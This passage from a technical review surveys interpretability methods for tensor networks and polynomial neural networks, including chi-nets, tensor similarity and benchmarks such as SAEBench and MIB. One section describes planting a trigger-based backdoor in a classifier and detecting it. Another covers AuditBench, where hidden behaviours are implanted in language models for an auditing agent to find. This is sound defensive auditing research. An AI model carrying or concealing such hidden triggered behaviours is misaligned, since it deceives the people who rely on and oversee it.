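| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation, two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

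The correlation more than tripled even though the layer's weights stayed the same. Someone who had stopped after the first autoencoder would have concluded that the layer was too complicated for this method, and would have had little indication from the reconstruction error that the autoencoder was the problem.

Some eigenvectors have several meanings. In the single-layer story model, the top eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to "love to", which can precede almost any verb, and to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, like the singular vectors in a canonical form, so one concept can be split among several of them. Pearce and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest decomposing the tensor with methods that do not require perpendicular directions, such as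 the dictionary learning behind sparse autoencoders.

### Deeper networks

Each stacked bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so three layers give degree eight. One can apply the eigenvector method repeatedly, using each eigenvector of the last layer as the output direction for the layer before it. But the number of eigenvectors is multiplied by the network's width at every step, so three layers of 300 units give 27 million eigenvectors for each output. *Weight-based Decomposition* uses the procedure on a two-layer network and concludes that it probably won't scale to large models.

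Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this growth by treating the whole network as a tree. A bilinear layer uses its input twice, so a stack of $L$ layers uses the original input $2^L$ times. Drawing each use separately gives a tree tensor network in which all cores at the same level are identical. They call such a network a χ-net, and they simplify it in three steps:

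1. Work from the inputs to the output and make every core preserve lengths, as in the canonical form of any tree.
2. Work back from the output. At each bond, calculate how much each direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network, and use the eigenvectors of the result as the new bond values.
3. Drop the directions that contribute least.

Because the cores in each layer are identical, one calculation per layer is enough. The total computation is proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width.

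Dooms and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that is harder than MNIST. Their network had three bilinear layers of width 256 and classified about 85% of test images correctly. They could remove about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The effective number of dimensions at the network's four bonds ranged from 83 to 229 when they analysed each layer separately, but only from 2 to 13 when they analysed the network as a whole. Most of what each layer could do therefore made no difference to the final output, which analysing single layers would not have revealed.

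The simplified network was also nearly linear in its first two layers. Each layer includes a constant 1 in its inputs, so it can pass on a value without multiplying it by another. Products with this constant made up about 90% of the size of the first two cores. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the eigenvectors of the last layer back to the pixels almost as if the earlier layers were absent, and the resulting pictures looked like digits.

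That makes the network easy to interpret, but it also means the experiment did not test the method on complicated interactions between layers. The task hardly required depth, since a version with one bilinear layer reached 83.8%, only 1.6 percentage points less than the version with three. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret. They also prove a limit on how much dropping directions can change the network's tensor, but not on how much it can change the loss.

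### The cost in performance

In Dooms and colleagues' comparison on SVHN, conventional networks were more accurate than χ-nets at every depth from one to four layers, by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the two as equally accurate.

The results for language models are more encouraging. Sharkey cites tests by Noam Shazeer on models of about 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as standard ones and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. SwiGLU, which many current models use, also multiplies two weighted sums but first applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of them. Pearce and colleagues found that, in a small model, SwiGLU needed 6% less data than the bilinear version to reach the same loss, but the difference disappeared when both versions trained for the same length of time. They also converted a trained model with 1.1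 billion parameters by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same further training without the change.

These experiments changed only part of each model. A transformer also has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and standard attention uses an exponential function, which is not a polynomial. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) also replaced standard attention with a product of two linear attention patterns. At about 500 million parameters, the resulting model needed roughly 4% more data than a conventional one to reach the same loss.

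Riggs gives several reasons for caution. The new attention layers added about 10% more parameters, and in smaller models the polynomial versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for standard attention. Riggs estimates that the new attention is between 15% worse and 10% better. The model also rescales some of the quantities that attention compares, a step outside the tensor network, so the 4% figure comes from a model that is not quite fully polynomial. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the largest leading models, which are far bigger than any of these.

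### A cosine between two functions

Interpretability researchers often need to know whether two networks, or parts of networks, do the same thing, for example to check that a simplified layer still computes what the original did. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for polynomial networks called tensor similarity. They argue that a good measure should depend only on the models and not on a data set, ignore changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged, and be efficient to calculate for large networks. Comparing two models' outputs on test data fails the first criterion, and comparing their weights directly fails the second. The team suspects that no measure can meet all three criteria for conventional networks.

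Comparing weights can make two layers that compute the same function look unrelated. In the earlier example, swapping the two factors to get $(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ leaves the function unchanged but changes the weights from (1, 1, 1, −1) to (1, −1, 1, 1). The cosine between these two lists is 0.

Tensor similarity is also a cosine, but between the weight tensors $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ of the two models:

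$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{B}) = \frac{\langle \mathbf{A}\,|\,\mathbf{M}\,|\,\mathbf{B}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_{\mathbf{M}}\,\|\mathbf{B}\|_{\mathbf{M}}}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{M}$ determines which differences between tensors affect their similarity. In the simplest version, it replaces each tensor with its symmetric part. Both layers in the example then become diag(1, −1), and their similarity is 1.

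One can get this result without building the tensors. For two layers with one output each and weights $\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}', \mathbf{v}'$, the numerator is proportional to

$$(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}')(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}') + (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}')(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}')$$

The second term keeps the swap from affecting the measure. For the swapped layers, the first term is 0 × 0 and the second is 2 × 2, for a total of 4. Comparing either layer with itself also gives 4, so the similarity is 4/√(4×4) = 1.

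For deeper networks, the calculation works up from the inputs. At the first layer, it compares every unit of one network with every unit of the other using the formula above and stores the results in a matrix $G$. At the next layer, it uses the same formula but replaces products such as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}'$ with $\mathbf{w}^{T}G\,\mathbf{w}'$, so that two weights count as similar if they apply to similar units. Summing the last layer's results over matching outputs gives the numerator. Each layer requires only a few matrix multiplications, although the full tensor of a deep network would be far too large to store.

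Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity equals 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. The proof relies on every polynomial of a given degree corresponding to exactly one symmetric tensor. But making the whole tensor of a deep network symmetric would take too much computation, as they explain in an appendix, so the layer-by-layer calculation only makes each layer symmetric. As a result, for networks with more than one layer, a score of 1 still proves that the functions match up to a positive factor, but a low score does not prove that they differ. For example, one network might calculate $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another calculates $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ and multiplies those. Both compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but no first-layer unit in one network resembles any first-layer unit in the other, so $G$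 contains only zeros and the calculated similarity is 0.

### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on SVHN, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The model then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on normal test images remained at 81%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

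They saved copies of the model before and after the attack and compared them in pairs. The separation is the average similarity between copies from the same side of the attack minus the average between copies from opposite sides. A larger separation means the measure distinguishes the two groups more clearly.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
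| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity distinguished the copies better than any other measure that does not require the trigger, and restricting it to the affected class made the difference clearer. An investigator would not know which class was affected, but could calculate the similarity for all ten.

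The advantage over the cosine of the weights is modest. That cosine also does better here than it would in general, because all the copies come from one continuous training run and their units stay in the same order. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not report the separation for a model that received the same amount of extra training without the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the 0.24 comes from the backdoor. The test also requires a copy from before the attack, which someone who receives only the finished model does not have.

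### Following a model through training

In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues included the missing control, a stage of further training on unchanged data. They trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. After adding 9, they ran the control stage, then trained without 9 so that the model would forget it, and finally restored it. For the output that scores the digit 9, tensor similarity grouped the models that had forgotten 9 with those never trained on it. The models from the control stage stayed grouped with the models that could recognise 9, so further training alone was not enough to produce the split. Comparisons of outputs and of weight matrices showed the same pattern much more weakly.

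They then trained a second model from a different random starting point, and subtracted the tensor it had before learning 9 from the tensor it had afterwards. The first model's similarity to this difference rose when that model learned 9, fell when it forgot 9 and rose again when it relearned it. This is stronger evidence for the measure than the backdoor test, because the two models were trained separately and comparing their weights directly would have meant little.

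A third model learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. In this standard example of grokking, the model memorised its training examples long before it could answer new ones. Earlier research had shown that networks solve this task by representing numbers as waves of certain frequencies. Tensor similarity divided the training into three periods: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. It kept changing after the model had reached perfect accuracy on new examples, and the frequencies did not settle until near the end of training. The researchers needed the frequencies to identify what was changing in the model, because tensor similarity showed only when changes happened.

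The largest test used a language model with two layers of polynomial attention and about 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 copies saved during training, tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest copies from the rest. The model's predictions of common word sequences did change through most of the training, but nobody knows what happened at the transitions, so they can't be checked against a correct answer. The result shows that tensor similarity can be computed for a small transformer, but is weaker evidence that the periods are meaningful.

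### Random inputs and real ones

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also connect the measure to behaviour. Suppose that every input is an independent random number from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, the average product of their outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_A(\mathbf{x})\,f_B(\mathbf{x})] = 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(AB) + \mathrm{Tr}(A)\,\mathrm{Tr}(B)$$

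One can therefore calculate how similarly two models behave over all such inputs without generating any. Including the second term can change the result considerably. For $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, the first term is 0, so the plain cosine between the symmetric matrices is also 0, but the similarity with both terms is 1/3 because neither function is ever negative. The paper's layer-by-layer calculation includes only the first term, so it does not exactly measure average behaviour on Gaussian inputs.

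Real inputs are not Gaussian. An image of independent random pixels looks like static, and two classifiers could agree on every photograph but respond differently to static. Detecting such differences is useful for finding backdoors, since a trigger is by design absent from normal data. It is less useful for judging whether a simplified model will work in practice.

To see how much the assumption matters, the researchers trained small models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using inputs from nine different distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the models' outputs was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so many weights had almost no influence on the answer but still counted towards tensor similarity. Images often have constant inputs too, such as the blank borders in MNIST.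 Results from four-input models are therefore weak evidence of how closely the measure would follow behaviour on photographs or text.

Choosing an $\mathbf{M}$ that reflects real data would make the measure depend on a data set, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

### Equivalence without understanding

Tensor similarity measures whether two models compute the same function, so it can equal 1 for two networks that nobody understands. It can help with understanding only if someone first proposes an explanation in the form of a simpler polynomial. For example, if someone explains $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ by its first eigenvector alone, as $x_1^2$, the cosine between the symmetric matrices is about 0.71, which shows that the explanation leaves out something substantial. The cosine does not measure whether $x_1^2$ is easy to understand. In a deep network, tensor similarity could also give a correct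 explanation a low score if the explanation groups the multiplications differently from the model, as in the example of $x_1x_2x_3x_4$.

A score of 1 also allows the two functions to differ by a positive factor. Two classifiers that differ in this way always choose the same class, but one can be far more confident. With softmax, outputs of 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 73%, while outputs of 10 and 0 give it more than 99.99%.

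The method does not apply to most current models, because their activation functions and attention are not polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They argue that polynomial networks would be useful as test beds even if they never matched conventional networks. They acknowledge that their experiments detect changes more convincingly than they identify which parts of a model are responsible.

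In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a short algorithm that explains how they perform a task. This question is closer to human understanding than whether the models compute identical functions. Two models can follow the same algorithm and still compute different functions, for example if one makes more mistakes. But they point out that researchers have no precise definition of a valid interpretation, whereas equality between polynomials is precisely defined.

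## How interpretability is tested in neural networks

Researchers have put far more effort into testing interpretability for ordinary neural networks than for tensor networks. Common benchmarks exist for neural networks, some with known correct answers, but researchers have not agreed on a single measure there either.

### Experts, volunteers and formulas

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels. At the application-grounded level, experts use the explanations in their real work. For a diagnostic aid, for example, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends having doctors make diagnoses with it and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. Such studies are slow and cover one application at a time. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), language-model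 researchers rarely do them.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. *Explain To Decide* (2023) also lists counterfactual simulation, where people work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a formula, such as the number of features an explanation mentions. It requires the fewest resources, but its usefulness depends on whether the formula tracks what people understand. All the measures of tensor networks described so far, from entanglement entropy to best-tail purity, are of this kind.

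### Eight tests for sparse autoencoders

Most benchmarks for language models are functionally grounded too. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the tests cover eight things that good features should make possible.

| Test | What it measures | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
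| Loss recovered | How well the model works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations | The model's normal performance |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it is active | The feature's activations |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, such as sentiment | Labelled texts |
| Absorption | Whether a feature for "starts with S" misses some words that start with S | Spelling |
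| RAVEL | Whether one can move Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak | Known facts |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting gender features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Labelled texts |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one class leaves other classes intact | Labelled texts |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | Exam questions |

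Loss recovered, for example, is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ is its loss with zeros in place of the activations. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight tests, and the ranking depended on the test. The Matryoshka design, which learns coarse and fine features together, was slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction but did best on five tests at typical levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved results on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs they worsened results on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The researchers conclude that combining the scores into a single number would not be meaningful, because the weights would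 be arbitrary.

Some of the tests also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, evaluated one autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds. With 50 features deleted, its average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094. Two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as that average, for a single run of each to reliably distinguish them. With 500 features deleted, scores on this test and on spurious correlation removal fell as autoencoders trained for longer, as if training made them worse.

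Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features to measure autoencoders' true quality. A perfect autoencoder built from those features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five, but even that did not consistently separate variants of the same design.

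All eight tests could run unchanged on a sparse autoencoder with a factorised encoder, such as KronSAE, because they need only its features and reconstructions. The sparse probing test could run on the bond features of an MPO layer in a language model, but the score for any one feature would depend on the gauge. Loss recovered would be uninformative for an MPO that represents its layer exactly, because the score would always be 1. None of the tests could run unchanged on a chain trained on images or hospital records, because they all use text.

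### Circuits and causal variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for locating the parts of a language model that perform a task. One track tests methods for finding circuits, which are subsets of the model's components and the connections between them. The tasks are naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

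To test a circuit, one runs the model but gives everything outside the circuit the activations it would have on an altered input, for instance with the two people's names swapped. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is a circuit with nothing in it. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole model's preference. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the connections and averages its distance from 1, so lower scores are better. A companion score, the area under the faithfulness curve, rewards methods that find the components that help the model.

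The benchmark separates good methods from chance. Random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75 on the distance measure, while the best method overall, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scored 0.00 to 0.22, depending on the task and model.

Mueller and colleagues trained one small model to use a particular circuit, so they knew which connections a correct explanation should identify. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, instead of estimating it, scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the exact method is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of changing several at once. Exact calculation, which is also the main attraction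 of tensor networks, did not lead to a correct explanation in this test.

The other track tests whether a model uses a proposed algorithm. An algorithm for addition might have a variable for the carry, and the researcher has to find the internal features that store it. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the chosen features store the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. The table gives averages over layers for two language models.

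| Kind of feature | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to fit the algorithm | 76% | 31% | 54% |
| Neurons | 63% | 33% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 54% | 32% | 38% |
| Whole activation vector | 43% | 29% | 35% |

Researchers developed sparse autoencoder features as an improvement on neurons, but the features generally did no better. The trained directions did best in most cases, as expected, because they were trained to maximise this score. The results for Gemma-2's carry variable are at chance. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a way that linear methods cannot find, so one cannot tell from a low score whether the method or the proposed algorithm is at fault. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved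 on these baselines, with substantial gains from nonlinear methods.

Both tracks could run unchanged on a language model with MPO layers or on a polynomial language model, if the model were good enough at the tasks. GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, answered only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

The swap test needs only an internal vector, so in principle it also works for a native chain, with new tasks. The vector at a bond depends only on the features to its left, so swapping the whole vector gives the same output as a hybrid input, with the left features from one example and the right features from another. Ordinary queries would reveal just as much. Swapping only part of the vector would test the chain's internal structure. The usual search covers every rotation of the vector, so a rotation at the bond would not affect the best score, but stretching the bond values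 could. Putting the chain into a canonical form first would remove that problem.

### Methods that disagree

Attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the input features, often give conflicting answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. In an online study, 86% of responses indicated that people resolved conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), measurements across six methods and four benchmarks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable.

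Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that their disagreement is informative only when both use the same baseline and the same definition of an absent feature. Shapley values, for example, change with the baseline. Computing them exactly on a tensor train would remove disagreements caused by sampling error, but not those caused by different definitions.

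### High scores for random features

A measure of what a network has learned should give a low score to a network that has learned nothing. Several popular measures fail this check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with baselines that used random features. According to Chanin's summary, the random features matched the trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem when the language model itself is random rather than trained.

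One plausible reason is that an untrained network still produces different activations for different words. A feature might then respond to a single word, so its activity would be easy to describe and predict. The score would be high because the text has structure, even though the network has learned none of it. A control therefore matters as much as the score, as the dense control for MPO layers also showed.

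Scores can also change for unimportant reasons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that one of several automated scores for features ranked the features less consistently than chance across repeated random draws. The features themselves also vary between training runs. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when one retrains the same autoencoder from a different random seed.

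### Several explanations for one network

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates how a trained network computes XOR, using one with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to check every possible circuit.

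One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as a series of logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' activations. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement each step. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score on this measure, which MIB uses for causal variables, therefore does not establish which algorithm a network follows.

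When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are tiny and their tasks are simple, so the counts do not carry over to language models, but nobody has shown that larger networks avoid having many valid interpretations.

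A canonical form would not limit a tensor network to one explanation, because it only fixes the cores. Méloux and colleagues kept the weights of each neural network fixed and still found many explanations.

### Judging explanations by their use

One response is to accept that several explanations may fit and to prefer the most useful one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift in this direction at the AI company Anthropic, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

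*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a practical test is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. For example, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the data changed.

Usefulness is also hard to predict from formulas. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studied Shapley explanations with professional analysts. Better scores on the standard criteria were not associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak agreement between automated scores and people's ratings, and combining several scores did not reliably help. People's ratings are also an imperfect standard, because a person can be confident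 in a wrong explanation.

*AuditBench* (2026) gives investigators something definite to find instead of relying on ratings. Researchers implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and measured how often an AI agent discovered them with different tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not improve the agent's results. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model. A chain trained on images or hospital records could not replace these language models, but researchers could implant behaviours in tensor networks in the same way. The backdoor test of tensor similarity was a small step in that direction, although it did not involve an explanation.

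## Why tensor-network studies cannot yet be compared

Valverde and colleagues conclude in their April 2026 review that the literature "still lacks standard metrics and protocols" for judging how interpretable tensor networks are. They also credit quantum information theory with "precise metrics" on what information a model captures and how its features interact. These statements are compatible because a metric can be precise without measuring interpretability. For example, anyone who computes the entanglement entropy of the two-question model will get about 0.33. But entropy would measure interpretability only if it also tracked how well people can understand or use a model, and researchers have not established that it does.

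Tensor-network studies have not agreed on whether high entropy is good. Felser and colleagues took it as a sign that a feature of a particle jet mattered, and Pomarico and colleagues took uniformly high entropies as support for their selection of brain regions. But a model with low entropy effectively uses fewer bond values and is simpler in that sense, so high entropy is a drawback when judging a model by its simplicity.

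Researchers can compare compression results by parameter count and accuracy, but they cannot yet compare interpretability results in a similar way. When Hamreras and colleagues factorised a small image classifier, they reduced it from 63,050 parameters to 19,002, and its accuracy fell from 98.22% to 97.79%. If a different factorisation used fewer parameters and made fewer mistakes on the same images, researchers would agree that it was better.

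### Seven candidate measures

The table lists the main measures that researchers have used or proposed for tensor networks and polynomial networks.

| Measure | Computed from | Does gauge change it? | Does it need data? | Can it score an ordinary neural network? | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement entropy | Singular values across a cut | No | No, once the model is trained | Only with few enough inputs to tabulate | Accuracy after dropping features |
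| Quantum mutual information | Entropies of two features and of the pair | No | No, once the model is trained | Only with few enough inputs to tabulate | Very little |
| Bond dimension | Size of the cores | No | No | Only with few enough inputs to tabulate, or after approximate conversion | Accuracy after dropping small singular values |
| Shapley tractability | The type of model and of background distribution | No | No, but the values themselves need a baseline or background | Yes, and the problem is intractable in general | Mathematical proof |
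| Best-tail purity | Bond features on labelled images | Yes | Yes, with labels | Yes, on any hidden layer | A dense control, which scored higher |
| Eigenvector consistency | Bilinear layers from several training runs | No | Only to train the models | No | Repeated training |
| Tensor similarity | Weight tensors of two polynomial networks | No | No | No | Planted backdoors and known changes in training |

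Gauge freedom affects only one of the seven measures, so it is no longer the main obstacle to comparing models. The bigger problems, shown in the last two columns, are that most of the measures do not apply to ordinary neural networks of realistic size and that the tests have little in common.

### Different questions

Wetzel and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretations, which explain a model's internal operations, from functional ones, which explain how its outputs depend on its inputs. They also distinguish local interpretations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones. Finally, they separate interpretations that verify an idea researchers already had from those that discover a new one.

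The measures in the table differ along these distinctions. A Shapley value is functional and local. Purity is mechanistic, because it describes features inside a layer. Tensor similarity is functional and global, and it can verify a proposed explanation but cannot produce one. A model could therefore do well on one measure and badly on another without contradiction.

Two measures can even rank the features of a single model in nearly opposite ways. In their cybersecurity study, Aizpurua and colleagues call feature 2, the path of the program that started a process, one of the most useful for recognising attacks, because its values were far less probable in attacks than in harmless events. If the paper numbers its features consistently, feature 2 also has one of the lowest entropies, below 0.2, which the researchers take to mean that it is largely independent of the others. Feature 20 has one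 of the highest entropies, but its average probability was higher in attacks (0.24) than in harmless events (0.16), which by the researchers' rule may make it less informative.

The conflict over feature 2 arises because a feature that hardly ever changes in normal use must have low entropy, but a change in it is alarming precisely because it is rare. Suppose one path has a probability of 93% in harmless events and another has 7%. The average probability is then 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87, as in the study, and the entropy can be at most about 0.25. An analyst who dropped the features with the lowest entropy would lose one of the best signs of an attack.

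Researchers also use the same name for different quantities. Aizpurua and colleagues define mutual information by the classical formula, which uses the probabilities of the features' values, and then say that one can rewrite it using the entropies of reduced density matrices. The second formula gives quantum mutual information, which is generally a different number. For the two-question model, the values two papers report as "mutual information" could differ by a factor of more than three.

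### Comparing tensor networks with neural networks

The central claim in this literature is that tensor networks are more interpretable than neural networks. Testing it requires a measure that applies to both, but the measures from physics were designed for tensor networks.

For small problems, one can get around this. With 20 yes/no features, one could run a neural network on all 1,048,576 possible inputs, arrange the outputs as a 1,024×1,024 matrix and compute its singular values. These would give the network's entropy across the middle cut, which could be compared directly with a chain's. The same calculation is impossible for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. One could first convert the network into a chain, but the chains Pareja Monturiol and colleagues built from MNIST networks had outputs too inaccurate for this purpose.

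Tensor similarity does not apply to conventional networks, but running two of them on random Gaussian inputs gives an estimate of how similarly they behave. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues made this comparison for their small language model, but it did not reveal the distinct periods of training that tensor similarity did, so it is not a straightforward substitute.

Researchers have also missed comparisons that were possible. Pomarico and colleagues took their Shapley values from XGBoost, but they could have computed them for the chains as well, so that the entropies and the Shapley values described the same model. With 30 features, a bond dimension of 400 and a fixed baseline, the exact calculation takes a few hundred million multiplications per patient, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

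Shapley tractability does allow a comparison with neural networks, and Shapley values are more tractable for tensor trains. But this compares types of model, so it cannot help anyone choose between two trained tensor trains. It also depends on the exact problem, since the theorem by Marzouk and colleagues requires features with finitely many values. The theorem therefore does not directly cover a tensor train trained on continuous measurements with a background of continuous values.

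### Choices that change the score

Even two tensor networks are hard to compare if their designers made different choices, such as different feature maps. Stoudenmire and Schwab's map turns the values 0 and 1 into perpendicular vectors. Pomarico and colleagues drop its factor of π/2 and use $(\cos x, \sin x)$, so their vectors for 0 and 1 overlap by cos 1 ≈ 0.54.

Suppose a model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. With the first rule, the weight table is the identity matrix and the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With the second rule, the table that gives the same four outputs has singular values of about 2.18 and 0.65 and an entropy of about 0.28. Someone who compared the entropies would conclude that the features interact much less in the second model, although both models give the same outputs.

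The order of the features matters too, and some researchers use the measures to choose it. Aizpurua and colleagues suggest placing features with high mutual information next to each other in the chain. This is sensible for efficiency, but two teams with the same data could use different orders and get different entropies at the middle bond.

Whether a measure is practical can depend on the network's graph. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) finds that interactions between features, like single-feature Shapley values, can be computed quickly on parallel processors for tensor trains but are #P-hard to compute for tensor networks of arbitrary shape.

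A purity score means little unless one knows how many images were examined, because purity depends on that number. Hamreras and colleagues used 100 images at each extreme for their main result, but found that purity was highest with ten. They point out that smaller groups tend to have higher purity whatever the feature. Ten random MNIST images have an average purity of about 0.27, compared with about 0.15 for a hundred.

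### Tests with a known answer

To test a measure, researchers need cases where they already know what it should show. Such cases are rare for tensor networks, but some studies have used them. Pearce and colleagues recovered a hidden image from a bilinear classifier. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues made a model forget the digit 9 and checked that tensor similarity detected the change. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues identified the phase of a quantum state whose properties physicists already knew. Heidari and colleagues compared their Shapley values with values from enumeration.

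These tests do not form a benchmark, because each one fits a particular method. The hidden-image puzzle comes closest, since researchers have solved it with different methods. But Pearce and colleagues solved it on their own bilinear network, so comparing their solution directly with the earlier ones would require a network on which all the methods work.

Controls are also uncommon. The dense control in Hamreras and colleagues' experiment changed the interpretation of their main result, which suggests that other studies need controls too. Studies that measure entropy could use a chain trained on shuffled labels as the control.

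Studies with people are harder to find. The work on cybersecurity, heartbeats and film reviews did not include any.

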